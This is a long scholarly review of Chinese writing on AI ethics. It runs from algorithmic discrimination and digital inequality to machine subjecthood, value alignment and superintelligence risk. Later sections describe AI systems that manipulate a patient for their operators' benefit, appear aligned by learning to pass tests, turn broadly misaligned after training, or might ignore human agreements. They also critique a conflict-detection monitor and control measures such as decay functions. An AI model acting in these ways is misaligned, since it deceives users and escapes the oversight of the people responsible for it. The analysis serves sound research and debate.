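People who still have jobs, or are looking for them, increasingly depend on algorithms that decide who gets hired or gets a loan. In the abstract of his 2024 paper on algorithmic discrimination, Sun denies that such algorithms are "value-neutral" and says discrimination can come from the designer's standpoint, the data, values built into the algorithm itself, the people who act on its results, or the system's own evaluations and decisions.

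A bank's lending system could go wrong in all of these ways (the example is not Sun's). Its designers may define a good loan as a profitable one, whatever it does to the borrower. Its training records may come from years when the bank's officers turned migrants away. The algorithm may penalise a bad loan much more than an unfair refusal, and the staff may accept its scores without thinking. If the system then learns from its own decisions, it will have no data showing that the people it refused would have repaid.

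Sun says that algorithmic discrimination is more extensive, varied and accurate than the familiar kind, as well as better targeted and better hidden. Discrimination may be objectionable even when it doesn't misjudge people, which is the usual complaint against it. A shop that worked out exactly how much each customer could bear to pay would misjudge nobody, but its poorer customers might still have a grievance if they had nowhere else to go.

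Mao Junxiang and Guo Min (2026), however, argue in *迈向算法正义* ("Towards Algorithmic Justice") that algorithmic discrimination reflects old social problems and is not a new form of inequality produced by technology. The bank example supports them, because the officers' prejudice against migrants came before the algorithm. Sun could accept this and still say that the algorithm makes the prejudice worse, since it applies one officer's habits to every applicant in the country and leaves them no person to argue with.

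Sun proposes to establish all people as "value subjects", to embed justice in algorithms, and to evaluate and supervise those algorithms continuously. The first proposal probably means that a bank, for example, must judge its system partly by what the system does for applicants. Continuous supervision makes sense because a system that keeps learning may pass a test in January and fail it in June.

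Embedding justice is harder, because people disagree about what justice requires. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 80 in the richer group and 50 in the poorer group would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly and approved only those people, its approval rates would be 80% and 50%. To equalise the rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would default, who may end up worse off than without the loan. An engineer can program a system to approve everyone who would repay or to equalise approval rates, but can't determine from the data which rule is just.

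Mao and Guo discuss this in more detail than Sun's abstract does. They would let algorithms take protected characteristics into account, accept some special treatment for disadvantaged groups and give minorities more say over algorithmic decisions. A bank that does not know which applicants are migrants can't easily check whether it is treating them badly, though many people would expect fairness to require deleting such information.

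### Access, bias and lost work

The term "digital divide" often covers several different problems. *论数字不平等* ("On Digital Inequality", 2024) treats the divide as only the early stage of digital inequality, which now also includes unequal control of data, unequal treatment by algorithms and the power of platforms. Loss of work is another problem, and better access or fairer algorithms might do nothing to solve it.

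A 58-year-old cashier whose supermarket has installed automatic tills (not Sun's example) may be unable to apply for another job because she has never learned to fill in online application forms. If she does apply, the screening software may rank her low because of her age. Even if the software is fair, there may be no vacancy because every other supermarket has bought the same tills.

Some of Sun's proposals fit these problems better than others. To improve access, his paper on consumption recommends lifelong learning, which would help the cashier with the form. It would do less for people whom platforms shut out for refusing to hand over their data, which is his other worry about access. His plan for joint ownership of data addresses that problem more directly. The measures against biased decisions in his algorithm paper are the most specific of the three proposals.

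Sun's data tax, with individual shares in data capital, is probably his most useful proposal for dealing with lost work, since it would give people an income that did not depend on a job. But he wants companies to return profits, through the tax, to the people whose data they use. A cashier who stays offline produces hardly any data, so she would receive very little unless the state paid everyone the same amount.

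## Machine subjecthood, value alignment and the risks of advanced AI

Sun (2024) writes in the abstract of *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots* that robots' growing intelligence, and especially their autonomous behaviour, has shaken humanity's position as the only subject. He thinks robots may demand new "identities" and claim rights that only people have had. If they do, he thinks they should also take on the corresponding responsibilities and obligations. On this view, a screening program that rejects a cashier's job application could one day share responsibility for the decision.

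### What would make a machine a subject

Sun had already written about the status of AI in 2018, with Dai Yibin of Shanghai University's philosophy department. In the 2024 abstract he gives no criterion for being a subject, though he thinks autonomous behaviour puts the human monopoly in doubt. Autonomy alone would be a weak criterion, since even a robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route.

The Chinese philosophy of value sets a higher standard for being a subject, because a subject must also have needs and evaluate things according to them. A chatbot can evaluate an essay, but it is hard to name anything it needs. Running on electricity is not enough to show a need, since a lamp also runs on electricity and being switched off is not bad for the lamp. By this standard, present machines are probably not subjects, and later ones could become subjects only if things could go well or badly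 for them. Sun's "may" allows for that possibility, although the argument from needs is not his.

Hou (2022) reports several other criteria in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of the Chinese debate up to January 2021. Duan Weiwen thinks AI only imitates the functions of a subject, without will or self-awareness. Liu Yong'an requires conscious experience. Wu Tongli requires much less, and would count a machine as a moral subject if it could judge a situation for itself and adjust its rules to fit.

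Dai, writing alone in 2020, argued that robots cannot be moral subjects because they have no mental states. They might still be "moral patients", beings that people owe some moral consideration. Dai adapted the ideas of Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who grounded ethics in the encounter with another person's face. According to Hou, Dai would give a robot this status only if it had learned language and could actively engage with people, as a care robot might with an old man, or if someone had a meaningful relationship with it.

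Those conditions must have seemed fairly remote in 2020. Chatbots now talk fluently and some users are deeply attached to them, so Dai's argument may already apply. But it has the awkward consequence that a robot with an affectionate owner would deserve consideration while an identical robot still in its box would not.

Chinese philosophers still disagree about whether AI can be a subject. In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao describe AI as moving from tool to "quasi-subject". Li Ling and colleagues (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, deny on humanist grounds that generative AI can be a subject.

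### Duties without a subject

Sun also holds, in his work on the labour theory of value, that intelligent systems can take on some of the tasks and responsibilities of labour. Something can have responsibilities in a weak sense without being a subject. A lift, for example, has the job of carrying people upstairs, but nobody blames it for breaking down. In the stronger sense, having a responsibility means being able to understand it, neglect it and answer for the neglect.

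Companies fall in between. They owe taxes and damages although they have no minds, and the law could treat robots in a similar way. But a company pays from its own assets, and people run it. A robot that owned nothing would have to pay with its owner's money, so the duty would in effect be the owner's. Sun's claim about labour requires only the weak sense. His 2024 abstract seems to require the strong one, because he pairs obligations with rights, which people don't attribute to ordinary machines such as lifts.

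Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, takes the opposite view, that humans alone bear full responsibility for AI because robots lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. The point about self-awareness still stands, but the point about explanation is weaker now that language models can produce an explanation for any decision on request. Those explanations may, however, have little to do with what produced the decision.

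A Marxist objection comes closer to Sun's own concerns. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* (2026) rejects moral status for AI partly because granting it would cause a new kind of alienation, in which people give up their moral judgement and talk of the machine's responsibility hides who has power. Companies have a motive to encourage such talk. In 2024 Air Canada in effect told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. If Sun wants robots to have obligations, he needs to make sure that these do not replace the obligations of the robots' owners.

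### Whose values

Sun's proposal to embed justice in algorithms is a form of value alignment (价值对齐). He denies that algorithms are value-neutral, which leads fairly directly to an argument for alignment, though he does not put it this way. If a system will carry somebody's values anyway, choosing them openly is better than leaving them to chance or to the seller. His rules for doing so, from the papers on algorithms and consumption, are mostly procedural: transparency, ethical review, continuous supervision and a person to hold responsible when an algorithm is malicious.

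Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant (the example is not Sun's). A 74-year-old man with advanced cancer asks it whether he can stop chemotherapy and go home. He would rather have two months with his family than six on the ward. The hospital's managers have set the assistant to encourage patients to finish treatment, which improves the hospital's survival figures and income.

Sun wants to treat all people as "value subjects". By that principle, the managers' setting is clearly wrong, because what the extra months are worth depends on the man who has to live through them. The case is harder if his son asks the assistant to conceal the prognosis, as families in China often ask doctors to do, or if another patient urgently needs the bed. The son and the other patient are value subjects too, so the designers have to count them as well, but Sun's principle doesn't establish whose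 wishes should prevail.

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, would have the machine detect such conflicts and leave people to decide them. They want medical AI to serve the patient's welfare, protect the patient's right to know and choose, and stay under the supervision of doctors. Their system for handling conflicts compares two language models, the one in use and a reference model, as each predicts the next piece of text:

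ε = Σ (loss of the current model − loss of the reference model)

The loss measures how badly a model predicted the next word. If the current model gave that word a probability of 1/8 and the reference model gave it 1/2, the losses are 3 bits and 1 bit, which adds 2 to ε. When ε passes a threshold, the system stops and a second program looks for contradictory instructions. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so this program uses a four-valued logic in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. It can then mark an action as both required and forbidden without having to accept every other statement as true. A smaller language model describes the conflict in plain words for a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, whose ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

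The logic is sensible, but the alarm measures surprise rather than moral conflict. Patients often ask about stopping chemotherapy, so the model would predict the conversation well and the alarm would stay silent while the assistant talked the man out of going home. A patient with an unusual dialect might set it off by asking for water. Yang and colleagues want the system to catch at least 90% of moral conflicts, which seems unlikely if it relies on surprise. The committee could set a good general policy on prognosis and consent, but it could hardly meet whenever a patient asked a difficult question at night.

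### How values get into a machine

Xia Yonghong (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence"), distinguishes two technical approaches to alignment. In the first, engineers represent human values inside the system, as explicit rules or through training examples that people have labelled as right or wrong. In the second, people rate the system's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

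Xia doubts that either approach can work, because values depend on a mass of unwritten common sense. Here he follows Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who spent decades criticising AI. No handbook has a rule for how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. A good nurse shows patience in the way she turns a patient over, adjusting to small signs of discomfort, and a thumbs-up on a screen conveys very little of this.

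Even a machine that had all this knowledge would need to know which parts of it mattered at a given moment. Xia retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about robots that have to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, so the first robot pulls out both and blows up. The second can work out the consequences of its actions, but it is still considering whether moving the trolley will change the colour of the room when the bomb explodes. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it has so many to sort that it also runs out of time.

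This was a serious problem for the AI of the 1980s, but it is much less serious now. A current language model would mention the bomb at once, which suggests that people had written down far more common sense than Dreyfus supposed. Xia's point about nursing remains more convincing, because so much of that skill is manual.

Xia also thinks that a machine fails to do what people want either because it is not intelligent enough to grasp what they mean or because it is so intelligent that it has purposes of its own. The hospital's assistant fits neither description. It may understand that the man wants to go home and still steer him towards staying, because its settings reward that. Betley and colleagues report a more worrying case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained a language model to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training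 had presumably not erased the model's knowledge of what people value. Getting a machine to act reliably on human values now looks harder than getting it to understand them.

### Who answers for failure

Chinese regulators have started by assigning responsibility for AI ethics to institutions. *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, published in the *Xinmin Evening News* (October 2025), reports that measures on AI ethics make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for managing the ethics of their own AI work. Ethical reviews must check that responsibility is traceable, and developers must keep logs so that investigators can find the stage where a problem arose and who was responsible.

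In this case the log would show the managers' instruction. But if the managers had given no instruction, and the assistant had learned to favour treatment from the ratings of hundreds of doctors who each slightly preferred it, the log would show many small contributions and no single person to blame.

*试论人工智能的伦理责任* (2020), a paper from Sun's university, proposes a "hybrid" solution for such gaps. It treats people and machines as parts of one extended agent, and rejects the views that machines are merely slaves or are themselves moral subjects. Responsibility can then go to every party connected with the machine. This closes the gap, but each party can blame the others unless someone fixes their shares in advance. The hospital is the natural party to pay first, because it chose the assistant and can recover money from the developer afterwards. Giving the assistant its own obligations, as Sun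 might one day want, would not help the family much.

### Value symbiosis

Xia objects to alignment on moral as well as technical grounds. People do not share one set of values, their values change over time, and a single standard for machines would probably entrench those of the dominant group. He also warns that alignment could strengthen the power of whoever operates the machines, as happens in the hospital.

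Xia's alternative is AI with a body that can fail. People know what matters because they have fragile bodies that they must keep alive, and a machine that had to maintain itself would likewise develop values from the bottom up. Such a machine would have needs, so it would come much closer than a chatbot to being a subject in the sense used by Chinese philosophers of value.

It might also be dangerous, since nothing guarantees that its values would be friendly. In response, Xia proposes two design principles, which he calls "value symbiosis" (价值共生). Under mutual benefit, people and machines each do better when the other flourishes. He borrows from ecology the idea that two species with the same niche compete until one dies out, and suggests giving people and machines different niches. Machines could prefer deserts and people sunny fields, or machines could lay bricks and sweep floors while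 people wrote poems and did philosophy. Each side would also need something from the other, such as electricity that people might supply to machines.

Mutual recognition is meant to prevent conflicts that are not about resources. Xia observes that people have fought many wars over religion and ideology, and he expects communities of machines to develop values that differ from people's and from one another's. Each side should therefore respect the other's values and identity for their own sake. This requires some shared experience, just as recognising someone as a great poet requires belonging to a culture in which poetry matters.

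The division of labour already looks dated, since language models write poems more easily than robots sweep stairs. The dependence is also hard to maintain. Xia says that people must not let a superintelligence control the production of every resource or become more generally intelligent than they are, but a system limited in these ways would hardly be a superintelligence.

More fundamentally, symbiosis is itself a form of alignment, with a more tolerant goal. A machine that wants people to flourish and respects their values has particular values of its own, and its designers would have to build them in or make sure that they developed. Xia is right that the goal should leave room for people who disagree with each other, but his designers would still face the technical problem he set out to avoid. He accepts that each solution may bring new risks, in what he calls an "innovation-risk spiral",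 and does not claim to have settled the choice between the two approaches.

### Reverse value alignment

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, are more worried about what happens to people's values. (Sun Kaiqi, of Southeast University in Nanjing, is not Sun Weiping.) They argue that people are beginning to align themselves with AI, which they call "reverse value alignment" (逆向价值对齐), and they describe three stages:

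- Value deception: a system appears to share human values because it has learned to pass the tests, or because its maker advertises it as ethical. People stop being careful with it.
- Transfer of sovereignty: users come to depend on the system and adapt to it, for example by phrasing their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in the way it handles best.
- Reverse colonisation: people give priority to whatever a machine can calculate and neglect the rest. No machine has to intend this.

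The last two stages closely resemble Sun Weiping's new alienation. The first stage is new and explains why people might not resist. The evidence for the second stage is thin. People learned to type keywords into search engines without coming to think in keywords, and they could likewise change how they write prompts without changing what they value. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2026 article in *Science* that Yang and colleagues list among their references, offers the kind of evidence the argument needs, because it concerns what people intend to do for others.

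As a remedy, Sun Kaiqi and Wang want people to treat AI as a second subject on an equal footing, at least in principle. They would give it a body so that it can learn values through the senses. They would also limit its lifespan, abilities, resources and influence, for instance with a "decay function" that gradually reduces a model's performance until it stops working. These proposals are in tension, because if AI is an equal subject, designing it to deteriorate is a serious wrong. The limits are reasonable if AI is not an equal subject, but then calling it one adds nothing to the proposal.

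### Superintelligence and loss of control

In the 2024 abstract, Sun Weiping writes of "huge uncertainties and risks" and says that people and robots already compete in some fields for "subject status, governance and dominance". He does not estimate how likely people are to lose. He seems to expect a gradual contest, one field at a time, more than a sudden takeover. This and his warnings about "vassals" and "slaves" suggest that he fears subjection more than extinction. Both points are inferences from short texts.

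He proposes thoroughly rethinking existing theories and using the rapid development and many applications of intelligent technology to look for a solution. Some of his colleagues have proposed more drastic measures. Hou reports that Du Yanyong would limit how intelligent AI may become and where people may use it, and that Zhao Tingyang would build in a program that makes it destroy itself. Wang Tianen hopes that a future superintelligence could help work out which values to give AI, though people would have to trust it before it had those values.

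Yang Qingfeng, who led the Fudan report, thinks superintelligence calls for a new theory of risk. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang (2025) argues that superintelligence is a break from narrow and general AI rather than the next stage in a continuous development, because the tool becomes an agent and an "other". In the 2026 report, Yang and colleagues add that regulators usually treat a risk as an outside event with a probability and a severity, whereas superintelligence would change the people who are supposed to assess the risk.

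They call this "spherical risk" (球状风险), after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He holds that people always live inside shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to the nation, and that these spaces make them who they are. Their main example is an American man who became emotionally dependent on Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father is suing Google. They argue that the chatbot had taken the place of an intimate relationship but could not bear any of the responsibility a relative or partner would have had.

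This is a good reason to take emotional dependence seriously, but a poor argument that superintelligence brings a new category of risk, since Gemini in 2025 was not superintelligent. People can evidently become absorbed in a relationship with quite ordinary software. That supports Sun's view that the danger is already here more than it supports Yang's claim of a sharp break.

For superintelligence, Yang and colleagues propose a contract between people and machines that both sides could revise. A person who had refused all technological enhancement would have the same vote as a superintelligence. They argue that if the votes were unequal, the contract would be a command, and a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command from people too weak to enforce it.

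But people would be equally unable to enforce the contract. A superintelligence that lost a vote would need some other reason to accept the result, such as already caring about fairness, in which case its compliance would depend on alignment achieved before the contract was signed. Equal votes also favour whichever side can copy itself, because each copy would add a vote.

Sun Weiping's advice carries its own risk. Machines' faults can cause only limited harm as long as the machines can do only a limited range of things.

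The rapid development he wants to take advantage of will gradually remove that protection, and theoretical innovation would have to produce working safeguards before it is gone. The limits on abilities and resources that Sun Kaiqi and Wang propose would preserve the protection for longer if every developer accepted them.
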